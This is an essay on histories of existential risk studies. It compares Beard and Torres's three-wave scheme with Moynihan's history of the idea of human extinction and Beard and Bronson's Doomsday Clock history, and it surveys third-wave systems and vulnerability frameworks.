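# The "waves" histories of existential risk studies: Beard and Torres, Moynihan and the third wave

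## Existential risk studies and Beard and Torres's three waves

Existential risk studies is the research field concerned with human extinction and other disasters from which humanity could never recover. Its researchers study threats such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, climate change and artificial intelligence, and look for ways to make them less likely or less deadly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its central term. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail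 its potential". Under the second half of that definition, humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and it ran until 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) opened at Cambridge in 2012. SJ Beard is a senior research associate there who works on the ethics of extreme technological risk. Émile P. Torres, who had written an introduction to existential risk in 2017, spent several months at CSER as a visiting scholar in 2019. Together they wrote *Ripples on the great sea of life* (2020), a short history of the field that first circulated online and became the opening chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* in September 2024. The published version still stops at 2020, though a few of its notes cite later work. The title comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper, where he listed disasters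 including the world wars, smallpox and AIDS, and wrote that for humankind as a whole even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

### Four criteria and a prehistory

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, argue that existential risk studies has had three "waves" since 2002. They also call each wave a paradigm, a term they take from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and use to mean a set of concepts and practices. They distinguish the waves by how researchers define their key terms, what values motivate them, how they classify risks, and what methods they use.

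Beard and Torres base their history on their own reading. They cite papers, books, theses and blog posts across 142 notes, but offer no publication counts, interviews or rule for choosing texts. They modestly call the result "an interesting and useful story", and in the 2020 abstract they say they also want to help people in the field think more critically about their own work.

| | First wave (from 2002) | Second wave (after 2009) | Third wave (2010s onward) |
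|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Loss of humanity's potential, by extinction or otherwise | Loss of a large share of expected value | Looser; often "global catastrophic risk" or plain "human extinction" |
| Values | Total utilitarianism, transhumanism | Effective altruism, longtermism | Several ethical views, less interest in maximising future value |
| Classifications | Bangs, crunches, shrieks, whimpers; also by cause | Causes ranked by neglectedness, tractability and importance | By failing systems, vulnerability and exposure |
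| Methods | Tracing a cause to a catastrophe; anthropic reasoning | Expected value, Bayesian probability, expert surveys | Systems thinking, disaster studies, policy analysis |

Beard and Torres describe a prehistory before the three waves, made up of novelists and poets who imagined human extinction and scientists alarmed by their own fields. Byron imagined a lifeless Earth in "Darkness" (1816), Mary Shelley left only her narrator alive in *The Last Man* (1826), and H. G. Wells wrote both essays and fiction about extinction. Beard and Torres distinguish this idea from older stories of apocalypse, which almost always end with humanity surviving somewhere, on Earth or in an afterlife. They rely on the historian Thomas Moynihan to explain why the idea of a natural and final extinction came so late. The scientists include the physicists who started the Doomsday Clock in 1947, Rachel Carson,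 who wrote about pesticides, and Carl Sagan and his colleagues, who wrote about nuclear winter.

Both had limits. Novelists choose disasters that make good stories. The scientists usually followed one simple chain, such as from nuclear war to firestorms to soot in the stratosphere to famine. They also tended to oppose measures such as civil defence, partly because they feared that protection against a weapon would weaken the case for getting rid of it. Beard and Torres call this habit of studying each risk by its main trigger the "etiological approach", here called the cause-by-cause approach.

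### The first wave

Beard and Torres date the start of the field proper to Bostrom's paper, because he treated the threats together and shifted the worry from death and collapse to lost potential. They trace his outlook to two values. One is total utilitarianism, the view that acts are right insofar as they add to the total well-being in the universe. On this view, a new happy life is a gain, so a larger population is better as long as its members' lives are worth living. Many utilitarians disagree. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that they favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

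The view matters because the future populations it counts could be so large. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds 10¹³ stars, and that the region around an average star could support about 10¹⁰ people. That gives 10²³ people per century. He estimated 10³⁸ if our descendants turned planets into computers and ran human minds on them. On this scale, any disaster from which humanity recovers looks small compared with one that permanently prevents such a future.

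The other value is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Its adherents faced a dilemma because the technologies they hoped for could also be dangerous. Gene editing could slow ageing or produce a worse pathogen, and a machine far cleverer than people could solve their problems or kill them. Beard and Torres think the field grew out of this dilemma, as people who looked forward to such technologies came to see the harm they could do. The early circulation of Bostrom's *Existential Risks* is consistent with this account. He presented a version at a meeting in Palo Alto in April 2001. The next month, his announcement of the paper went to the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, and mentioned that he would present it again at the Transvision conference in Berlin.

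Transhumanism is also written into the classification. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes:

- A *bang* is sudden extinction, by accident or on purpose.
- In a *crunch*, human life goes on but humanity never becomes posthuman.
- In a *shriek*, a posthuman world does arrive, but it is a very narrow slice of what would have been possible and desirable.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things we value.

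Only the first of these makes sense to a reader who has no interest in posthumanity. One of the listed crunches is "technological arrest", in which the transition to posthumanity proves too hard. A world of healthy people who stay at roughly our level of technology forever would therefore count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom accepted this consequence and wrote that without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risk would be nil. The wording of the founding text thus strongly supports Beard and Torres's reading of the first wave.

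Bostrom derived a rule from the same reasoning, which he named Maxipok: maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb and acknowledged that there are other moral aims.

The first wave largely kept the approach of studying risks cause by cause. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 collection that Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, has separate parts on risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. This approach gave researchers a clear programme of tracing the path from trigger to disaster and then finding where to interrupt it. But it works only where the paths are few and simple enough to model.

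The newer method was anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we exist at a particular place and time. Its best-known product is the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie defended at length in 1996. It starts from the assumption that you are a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Up to 100 billion have been born so far. If the final total is 200 billion, your chance of having any given place in the order of births is one in 200 billion, and if the total is 100 trillion, it is one in 100 trillion. Your actual place is 500 times as probable on the smaller total, so whatever odds you gave the two totals beforehand should shift by a factor of 500 towards early extinction.

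Beard and Torres treat this kind of argument as characteristic of the first wave, and quote Bostrom's remark from 1999 that the doomsday argument is "alive and kicking". This is a little misleading about the founding paper, in which Bostrom wrote that the argument may be sound in theory but that applying it to our actual case would be a mistake, since some of its conditions do not hold. He thought other anthropic arguments were more promising, including one based on the absence of any sign of alien civilisations.

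Beard and Torres argue that the first wave had limited appeal. Few people are total utilitarians or transhumanists, and most people who heard that the field aimed to create 10⁴⁶ future people would think it absurd. They add that this does not necessarily make the first wave's claims false, but it did narrow the work to a few technological risks and put off possible collaborators.

### The second wave

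Effective altruism brought the field a new audience and far more money. The movement, which took shape after 2009, tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its members first focused mainly on global poverty, following the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that distance does not weaken our duty to help strangers. They compare causes by how neglected, tractable and important each problem is.

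Some of them then applied those questions to the far future. If most people who will ever live have not been born yet, improving their lives could matter more than anything we do for people alive now. Nick Beckstead's 2013 philosophy thesis set out this view, called longtermism, at length. The far future is also neglected, and Bostrom liked to point out that scholars had written more about dung beetles than about human extinction. Improving the future also seems tractable, since one obvious way to do it is to prevent human extinction.

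When causes are ranked this way, the top priority need not be the most likely disaster. According to Beard and Torres, the movement concentrated on artificial intelligence because its members judged that an extra researcher or an extra pound would achieve more there than in nuclear security or climate policy, where many people were already working. Biological risks became a higher priority for similar reasons.

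The definition changed as well. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value. They thought Bostrom's definition handled some cases badly, such as a worldwide totalitarian state that oppresses people for a long time and then falls.

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Torres's 2021 article in Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, quotes an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, saves 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶ lives in expectation, or a million people. The arithmetic is correct, but critics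 worry that if the future is large enough, almost any tiny probability of affecting it can outweigh the needs of people alive today. Effective altruists know the problem as "Pascal's mugging". A stranger says that he can create immense happiness or suffering, and that he will use this power against you unless you do as he asks. You are nearly sure that he is lying, yet obeying him has the higher expected value.

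Second-wave researchers took a Bayesian approach, treating a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something, which should change with new evidence. On this view, researchers can assign a probability to an event that has never happened. To get their estimates, they surveyed experts, built very simple models, or laid out the evidence and gave a best guess.

These methods were not entirely new. In 2002 Bostrom had already defined the probability of a risk as the "best current subjective estimate", and had said that putting the probability of existential disaster below 25% would be misguided. Beard and Torres concede that the methods have a long history and say only that they became prominent in the second wave. The first two waves therefore differ in method mainly by emphasis, but they differ more clearly in values, because an effective altruist need not want a posthuman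 future.

The money supported existing groups such as FHI and helped to found new ones: CSER in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and the Centre for Human Compatible AI in 2016. The Global Priorities Institute followed at Oxford in 2018. When they wrote, Beard and Torres thought that a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists with longtermist convictions.

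They again question how widely the values are shared. They write that most philosophers reject the impersonal ethics behind effective altruism, and that someone who finds the conclusion about tiny probabilities absurd can treat that as a reason to reject the argument's premises. They also suspect that some critics kept quiet for fear of diverting funds from the field, but admit that this is hard to verify.

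In Beard and Torres's account, the third wave brought in people and questions from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. These researchers ask what makes societies vulnerable as well as what might strike them. They expect catastrophes to come from several systems failing together, and they share no single ethical theory.

### How well the scheme holds together

Kuhn used "paradigm" for the framework that the members of a mature science share, and he described revolutions in which a new framework displaces an older, incompatible one. Beard and Torres also use the word, but they write that no wave has replaced the one before it and that many scholars have moved from one to another without noticing any great change of mind. They keep Kuhn's view that ideas come in bundles, so that a definition of existential risk tends to bring certain values and methods with it. This claim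 is much weaker than the claim that a revolution has occurred, and it is easier to defend.

Beard and Torres seem undecided about whether the bundles are compatible. In the introduction they hope to show that apparently contradictory claims offer "complementary perspectives on a common problem". In the conclusion they call longtermism and the systems-based approach "in many ways incompatible", while saying that both still offer valuable insights. Perhaps the methods are complementary but the values are incompatible. One researcher can estimate the odds of a pandemic and also study why hospitals would fail in one, but a person who wants to maximise future value will rank the same risks differently from a person who rejects that aim. Beard and Torres do not separate methods from values, and their scheme would be clearer if they did.

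Beard and Torres openly place themselves "squarely within the most recent paradigm", and their history reflects this. Their accounts of the novelists, the scientists, the first wave and the second wave each end with a passage on what held that group back. Their account of the third wave has no such passage and ends with lessons for the field to learn. They do make some criticisms along the way (one early framework "remains underdeveloped", and definitions have become less precise), and they later fault the whole field, themselves included, for being so white, male and English-speaking.

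Their account of "agential risk", Torres's term for the danger from people who might cause a catastrophe deliberately or by accident, also overstates the gap between Bostrom's work and Torres's. They write that Bostrom's 2002 paper looked almost exclusively at technology, and that the question of who would willingly destroy the world became a serious scholarly topic only from 2017. Yet Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first in his list of possible bangs, which he ordered roughly by probability, and he worried about a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" with an engineered virus. Torres later classified such people, which Bostrom had not done.

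The hardest case for the scheme is a later paper by Bostrom himself. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) he asked what would happen if some future invention made mass destruction easy or tempting in a world with weak policing, weak global governance and people of every sort of motive. He sorted the possibilities by what goes wrong:

- Individuals or small groups gain the power to do enormous harm ("easy nukes").
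- Powerful states gain a reason to strike first ("safe first strike").
- A great many people each do a little damage that adds up to ruin ("worse global warming").
- A technology devastates civilisation by accident, because nobody foresaw the danger ("surprising strangelets", after a hypothetical form of matter).

Beard and Torres discuss Bostrom's paper under the third wave, where it seems to belong because it classifies vulnerabilities. But they judge that he "clearly retains" the older focus on hazards, because he labels each vulnerability with an imagined technology and says less about the weakness itself. The paper therefore keeps the outlook of the first wave, although it dates from the third wave's years and uses something like its vocabulary. This means that the waves can't be defined by date. They can't be defined as groups of people either, since Cotton-Barratt helped to write the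 second wave's definition of existential risk in 2015 and in 2020 co-authored one of the frameworks that Beard and Torres count as third-wave work.

This flexibility makes the scheme useful for describing the field but poor for testing whether it changed. A recent paper on vulnerability counts as evidence of a new wave, and one on hazards counts as a holdover from an old one. To test for a change, someone would have to decide in advance how many of the four criteria a text must meet, then apply that rule to texts that Beard and Torres did not pick.

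### Torres after 2020

Torres became more critical of longtermism soon after the history first circulated. In July 2021, Torres called it "an immensely dangerous ideology" in *Current Affairs*, while insisting that people should still care about future generations. Later that year, in the *Aeon* essay *Against longtermism*, Torres wrote as "a former longtermist" who had defended the general idea in a book four years earlier, and called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world".

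At the start of the joint history, Beard and Torres use the phrase about ripples in their own voice, to say that the dangers humanity now faces dwarf the tragedies of its past. Torres later quotes it in the *Aeon* essay as evidence against Bostrom, arguing that someone who sees the world wars as mere ripples will see the next disaster of that size the same way and will not worry much about it. Bostrom's paper gives some support to each use. He wrote that such events had not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness, but also that to call a global risk endurable "is evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious".

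Earlier in 2021 Torres had argued against longtermism in a short book, and Haydn Belfield replied in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021). Belfield granted that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argued that longtermism does not need total utilitarianism or transhumanism. Ord defines existential risk as the destruction of humanity's potential and leaves open what people should do with that potential. On his view, humanity would not have failed if it chose, after reflection, never to become posthuman or leave Earth.

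This is close to the distinction that Beard and Torres had drawn between the first wave and the second. Torres's Current Affairs article almost drops that distinction, and takes "our potential" to mean posthumans, space colonies and vast computer simulations. Torres had some reason to merge the two waves, since most first-wave researchers embraced effective altruism and Ord's book draws heavily on the earlier work. Still, the joint history is a more careful guide to how the two positions differ.

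The paper is also milder than Torres's later reputation might suggest. Its objection to longtermism is that too few people share its premises, and Beard and Torres say that this does not make those premises wrong. Torres made the charge that longtermism is dangerous only later. The 2024 edition slightly obscures this order because its first note, attached to the phrase about ripples, cites the *Aeon* essay for criticism of Bostrom's perspective.

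## Longer histories of the idea of human extinction: Moynihan's "X-Risk"

Thomas Moynihan, the historian on whom Beard and Torres rely for part of their prehistory, studies an idea and not a research community. In *X-Risk* (2020), which grew out of his Oxford thesis, *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (2019), he asks when people first understood that humanity could disappear for good, and why it took them so long. He does not sort researchers into waves. He divides the past into four phases of belief, which he sets out in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), a timeline adapted from the book:

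- *Indestructible value* (prehistory to 1600). Nobody separates ethics from physics clearly enough to imagine a universe that has lost everything good.
- *Cosmic nonchalance* (1600 to 1800). People accept that planets can perish, but assume that the universe holds plenty of others with people on them.
- *Cosmic loneliness* (1800 to 1950). Many accept that extinction is possible and irreversible, but few think it urgent.
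- *Astronomical value* (about 1950 onward). Nuclear weapons make extinction a matter of policy, and around 2000 researchers develop a rigorous way to analyse it.

The phases describe what educated people, mostly in Europe, took for granted. All three of Beard and Torres's waves fall within the last two decades of the fourth phase.

### Apocalypse and plenitude

Moynihan distinguishes the idea of human extinction from much older stories about the end of the world. In the Christian apocalypse, God sorts good souls from bad, so the end completes the moral order (the word "apocalypse" means revelation). Extinction reveals nothing, and the physical world carries on without us. Moynihan writes that apocalypse gives "a sense of an ending" while extinction is "the ending of sense". The difference also matters in practice, because someone who believes that justice will win whatever we do has little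 reason to work out the odds of a comet strike.

In *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, Moynihan says that atheism may be necessary for the modern idea of human extinction but is not sufficient, since ancient materialists missed it too. He thinks they were held back by a deeper assumption, which the historian Arthur Lovejoy named the principle of plenitude in 1936. Moynihan gives three versions of it, from weakest to strongest: whatever can happen will happen; whatever can happen will happen again and again; and everything that can happen is happening now.

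The argument that humans would return after extinction depends mostly on the middle version. If "possible" simply means "happens sometimes", then humans are possible because they exist now, and they will exist again after any gap, however long. The weakest version does not imply this, because it requires only one appearance and humans have already appeared. Christian writers usually added that a good creator would leave no part of the world empty, but pagan philosophers could expect humans to return without thinking them especially valuable.

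The Roman poet Lucretius wrote that our world is ageing and will one day fall apart. A modern reader could easily mistake this for a forecast of extinction, but Lucretius also wrote that nature renews one thing from another, that no kind of creature is unique, and that other worlds have peoples of their own. Aristotle's view is less clear. Moynihan quotes him as saying that anything which always exists cannot perish, and takes him to include species. Lovejoy thought that Aristotle had rejected plenitude, because Aristotle wrote in the *Metaphysics* that not everything possible has to exist. Moynihan's claim about what almost everyone believed before the Enlightenment therefore depends on how one reads a fairly small number of old passages.

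### From Hooke to Lyell

Geology is the clearest test of the argument, and Moynihan works through it in a post on the *Journal of the History of Ideas* blog. If plenitude was the real obstacle, people should have been able to accept that species die out without worrying that humanity might too.

Medieval scholars explained fossils as "jokes of nature", minerals that imitated animals, according to *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a guide to *X-Risk* from the podcast Hear This Idea. The naturalist John Ray recognised that some fossils matched no known species, but supposed that the animals still lived somewhere unexplored.

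Between the 1660s and the 1710s, Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley could describe a catastrophe that killed everyone, but neither thought of it as final. Hooke thought that huge earthquakes had reshaped the planet and that many species were "quite lost", yet he imagined a learned civilisation before the last disaster, perhaps wiser than his own. Halley proposed that the shock of a comet could destroy every living thing, but he believed that this had happened several times before the present creation and that life had come back each time.

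In 1750 the French surgeon Claude-Nicolas Le Cat published a similar theory of ruin and renewal but did not say whether people would return after the next ruin. When a shocked reviewer demanded an answer, Le Cat replied that the earth already held enough buried men and animals to satisfy the curiosity of "the new inhabitants of the new world, if there be any". Moynihan treats the last four words as one of the first doubts about the old assumption.

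Some eighty years later, when nobody could reasonably deny prehistoric extinctions, the geologist Charles Lyell still argued that lost kinds of animal would return once the right conditions did. "The iguanodon might reappear in the woods", he wrote. A few years later the theologian Edward Nares drew the comforting conclusion: "Here then is no extinction for us". Lyell changed his mind only in the late 1850s, when he was close to Darwin and wrote in his private notebooks that the law of extinction must be the same for humans as for animals.

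Hooke, Halley and the early Lyell support Moynihan's argument well, because they had evidence for extinction and explained it away. The later Lyell supports it only in part. Moynihan concludes that Lyell now saw that nothing guarantees the return of human-like intellect, but in the same notebooks Lyell still expected "more intellectual beings" to take our place. He no longer believed that our species was permanent, but he still believed that mind was, and Moynihan's argument depends on the loss of that second belief.

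### Why Moynihan credits the Enlightenment

Other sciences also weakened the assumption. Montesquieu wrote in 1721 of humanity dying out through infertility, which required him to think of the species as one population. Joseph Lalande calculated in 1773 how likely a comet was to hit the Earth. Baron d'Holbach wrote in the same decade that our species would vanish if the Earth were destroyed, and mocked the belief that beings like us live on other planets. In 1802 the astronomer Wilhelm Olbers proposed that the asteroid belt was the wreck of a planet, and the political writer William Godwin was troubled that God had apparently left part of creation empty. Olbers was wrong about the asteroids, but his theory still helped to weaken the assumption.

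Moynihan thinks these discoveries also needed a change in philosophy, which he finds in Immanuel Kant. The idea that a mostly lifeless universe would be a waste is a human judgement, not evidence of what is out there. On Moynihan's reading of Kant, values are rules that reasoning beings choose to bind themselves by, so nothing in nature would maintain them if the last such beings died. He counts the discovery of extinction among the great achievements of the Enlightenment because people learned from it that they were responsible for whether anything of value survived. Kant himself was confident, though not certain, that extraterrestrials existed, and said he would bet everything he owned on it.

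The timeline suggests a slower change than this. Moynihan records that Laplace, in 1796, still expected civilisation to re-emerge after a comet strike, that early evolutionary theory encouraged a belief in steady improvement, and that confidence that human-like creatures would evolve again was still high in 1918. Biologists began to insist otherwise only in the 1960s. Enlightenment thinkers were the first to state the idea clearly, but it took almost two more centuries to become generally accepted.

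### Bostrom as a late heir

In this history, Bostrom joined an inquiry that was already under way. The timeline gives one line to his coining of "existential risk" in 2002, after entries for John Leslie's book on the doomsday argument and for the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that total extinction would be far worse than a disaster with a few survivors. In an earlier essay for The Conversation, *The end of the world*, Moynihan had described FHI as one of the "continuations and offshoots" of an Enlightenment project.

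If concern about extinction began with French and British naturalists, as in Moynihan's history, then transhumanism is one recent setting for it, and critics of Bostrom can reject transhumanism without giving up the concern. Doubts about transhumanism would count against the whole field if the concern had begun with transhumanists. Moynihan's history also makes any break between Bostrom and the third wave look small, since its fourth phase includes both.

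But calling Bostrom an heir implies that earlier writers passed something down to him. D'Holbach's book shows that the thought was available in the 1770s, but not that anyone at a transhumanist meeting in 2001 got it from him, even indirectly. Inheritance from late twentieth-century authors such as Leslie is much easier to believe.

Old texts are also poor evidence about why a field formed when it did. Lalande published his work on comets in 1773, and FHI opened 232 years later, so the idea alone was not enough to create the field. Moynihan suggests that the internet brought scattered groups together in the 1990s. That is plausible, but a historian would have to test it against mailing lists, grants and appointments.

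Moynihan also acknowledges that his history is limited because most human thoughts left no record. In the interview with Wiblin he compared himself to a palaeontologist, who should never assume that the oldest known fossil of a species was the first animal of its kind. Asked in effect what would refute him, he said an author from 300 BC with as much insight into humanity's future as Toby Ord. He admitted that this was a very demanding test. It is more demanding than necessary, because a single ancient writer who clearly said that humans would die out and never return anywhere would already damage the claim that nobody could think it.

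### Disagreement about the starting date

Beard and Torres also say that the idea is recent. They give four reasons, and refer readers for more on them to an article in the journal *Futures*, Moynihan's *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020):

- Scientists largely denied that species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons.
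- Until Darwin, they generally believed that a deep gap separated humans from the rest of nature.
- Religious accounts of the end dominated thinking about humanity's fate until the nineteenth century.
- Until after 1950 they agreed on nothing that could kill everyone, apart from the second law of thermodynamics, under which the universe slowly runs down.

Beard and Torres do not include plenitude on their list, although they mention cosmic cycles of rebirth just before it. The omission matters because it leaves only scientific evidence and the decline of religion to explain how the idea of human extinction arose. Halley is a good counterexample. He had described a way that everyone could die, and he thought that whole worlds of species had died before, but he still expected a fresh start.

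Moynihan also puts the first appearance of the idea in the eighteenth century, while Beard and Torres begin with artists of the early nineteenth. The summary at the head of their chapter gives the date as "the latter 19th century", but that is too late for their own examples of Byron and Mary Shelley.

Torres later settled on the middle of that century. The first part of Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024, released in 2023), "Existential Moods", divides the past by how vulnerable people believed humanity to be. Salon (2023) describes an assumption of indestructibility going back to the Greeks, followed by four major ruptures, three of them in the past 80 years. These ruptures divide the history into five periods. The chapter on the first rupture has "Entropy Death" in its title, after the physics of the 1850s.

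Torres and Moynihan agree about the ancient starting point but disagree about what counts as a change. Moynihan looks for the first people who could conceive of a final end, and finds them among a few eighteenth-century authors. Torres looks for shifts in how exposed people felt, which come later and cluster after 1945. Torres's scheme is therefore better suited to finding breaks in the recent past, which Moynihan's tends to obscure.

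### Two reviews

Tyler Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College, reviewed the book for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* in *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021). He accuses Moynihan of leaving out the worst part of the story, which is that several of the people Moynihan admires supported eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Harper reports that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book. In 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined that growing embryos outside the womb would save civilisation from the fertility of its "less desirable members". The biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that without eugenics "humanity will gradually destroy itself". Harper says Moynihan describes Haldane's programme only as a daring attempt to redirect our own evolution.

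Moynihan's timeline also doesn't mention eugenics. In it he credits Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal with the first coherent synthesis of ideas about existential risk, space colonies and "bioenhancement". He does write that after Darwin "fears of extinction are eclipsed by fears of degeneration". Huxley's warning shows that for some eugenicists these were the same fear, so the missing material belongs in a history of the idea, whatever one thinks of the field today. Harper's evidence is uneven, though, because several of the people he quotes, including the statistician Ronald Fisher, worried about the decay of civilisation rather than the end of the species.

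Harper also accuses Moynihan of sharing the techno-optimism of the billionaires who fund the field, and calls him FHI's "informal in-house historian". Moynihan was working with FHI around the time the book appeared. But Harper says he does not regard existential risk researchers as villains, and he calls Torres's claim that Bostrom's philosophy has the ingredients of genocide "rather hyperbolic".

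Moynihan has given a general answer in interviews. He concedes that Enlightenment thinkers often extended their universal ideals only to certain groups, with criminal results, but argues that their failures do not discredit the ideals. He also told Hear This Idea that he wanted to find cases of clear progress to counter a "suspicious" kind of history, which uses the past to discredit present values. This explains the omission but does little to excuse it, because a historian looking for progress needs to take extra care with the people who don't fit the pattern.

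The philosopher Kritika Maheshwari's 2022 review was much more favourable. She accepted the history and praised Moynihan for approaching extinction through Kant in a debate that consequentialists dominate. But she questioned the step from history to duty, because an account of why reasoning beings came to care about their survival does not yet justify everything they might do to secure it. An ethics that values reason alone might permit humanity to end all non-rational life if that were the only way to survive, which many people would find appalling. She also asked whether respect for the autonomy of actual people extends to people who might never exist.

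Moynihan has partly answered the first objection. He told Wiblin that he had given humanity "too much unique significance" in the book, and he now includes animals and other sentient beings among those whose lives matter. He also argues for survival without relying on history: we have been wrong about ethics before and probably still are, so we should preserve the chance to find out what is worth doing. This argument does not settle what we may sacrifice to avoid extinction.

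### Campaigners and the Doomsday Clock

A history of ideas includes little about people who organised marches. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) is a very different account, which uses the Doomsday Clock as a guide to 75 years of efforts to prevent catastrophe. SJ Beard wrote it with Rachel Bronson, who at the time ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that sets the Clock. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight in 1947, 17 minutes in 1991 and 90 seconds in 2023.

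Their main figures are scientists and campaigners. The physicist Joseph Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell started the Pugwash Conferences, which kept scientists on both sides of the Cold War talking and helped prepare for arms treaties. Russell also helped set up a civil disobedience group because he thought the press was losing interest in ordinary protest. Martin Luther King Jr. linked disarmament to racial equality, and Indigenous peoples resisted the use of their land for uranium mines and weapons tests. Beard and Bronson think scientists may have influenced policy most directly through the nuclear winter hypothesis, and cite Mikhail Gorbachev's remark to Ronald Reagan that Carl Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. Gorbachev's remark is weak evidence of cause, and the Doomsday Clock reflects the judgement of the *Bulletin*'s experts, so neither measures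 how much the campaigns achieved.

Beard and Bronson place the "true foundation" of the study of existential risk among scientists and philosophers working during and just after the Second World War. Three years earlier, in the history written with Torres, Beard had put many of the same people in the field's prehistory. The placement differs because the earlier history traced an academic field that treats all the threats together, while the later one traced the work of people trying to stop those threats.

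## The third wave: research on whole systems and calls for a pluralist field

The label "third wave" covers both a way of doing research and a demand about how to run the field. The research looks for the causes of catastrophe in how societies and ecosystems work, as well as in the hazards that strike them. The demand concerns who gets the money, whose values count and who decides which risks to take. Either could easily exist without the other. For example, a group with one funder and one moral theory could do excellent research on food systems, and a pluralist field would still have room for people who study only asteroids.

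### Thresholds, systems and vulnerabilities

An early study of this kind grew out of a few weeks that Seth Baum, who works on global catastrophic risk (the risk of serious harm worldwide), spent at a research institute in Kyoto in 2012. He and his host, Itsuki Handoh, noticed that two groups of researchers were studying global threats with different tools. Earth scientists set "planetary boundaries", limits on human pressure on the environment that lie a safe distance short of the point where a natural system might change abruptly. Researchers on global catastrophic risk try to lower the probability of disasters for humanity. *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms* (Baum and Handoh 2014) combined the two approaches.

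Baum (2014), in *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk*, explains the idea with carbon dioxide. A world that keeps to a boundary of 350 parts per million might still lose an ice sheet, because nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. Policymakers should therefore start by choosing an acceptable probability of crossing it. If T is the unknown threshold and p the acceptable probability, the boundary is the highest level b for which P(T ≤ b) is no greater than p.

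Baum and Handoh added thresholds for human society, beyond which civilisation could collapse. Their example is phosphorus from fertiliser, which runs into rivers and seas and lowers the oxygen there. In the worst case, most ocean life would die, though probably not for thousands of years. Baum calls this a major environmental harm but thinks civilisation might survive without seafood. The framework therefore leaves open whether a catastrophe for nature would also be one for people. It also keeps probability central, as the second wave did.

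At CSER, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, broke each scenario into three parts:

- A *critical system* fails. This is any system whose disturbance could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form, from the climate to the food supply.
- A *spread mechanism* makes the failure global. Winds can carry dust, airports can carry infected passengers, and a virus or a computer worm can copy itself.
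- People *fail to prevent or limit* the damage, through individual error, bad institutions or a lack of international cooperation.

Their example of institutional failure is the Fukushima nuclear accident. Before the accident, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also promoted it. Their table sorts eight scenarios by system and spread mechanism but leaves out failures of prevention. Without that category, a pandemic that escapes from a laboratory looks the same as one that starts because nobody was monitoring farm animals, though the two call for different policies.

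Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which also dates from 2018, borrowed three terms from disaster research. A hazard is the external source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people likelier to succumb, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake is a disaster only where buildings or institutions can fail under it and stand in an earthquake zone. They write the relation as a product:

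existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

If any factor is zero there is no risk, and halving any one of them reduces the risk by the same amount. The formula is more useful as a reminder than as a calculation, because there is no agreed unit for a civilisation's vulnerability. Liu and colleagues also allow for exceptions, such as a physics experiment that altered the laws of nature around the Earth, in which case preparation would hardly matter.

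They sort vulnerabilities by where they come from. Some are part of being human, such as our need for food and air. Others result from omission (the lack of an asteroid defence), negligence (electricity grids that a solar storm could knock out) or intention. Their example of the last is nuclear deterrence, which keeps missiles ready to launch in response to warning systems that can make mistakes. These categories will be familiar to lawyers, and they help to show where regulation could work. A legislature can fund an asteroid defence, for example, though it cannot remove the need for food.

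Liu and colleagues propose a change of method but keep Bostrom's definition of existential risk, on which the field was founded. They say the definition seems to describe the outcomes to avoid, but object that researchers have explored too few of the paths that lead to them.

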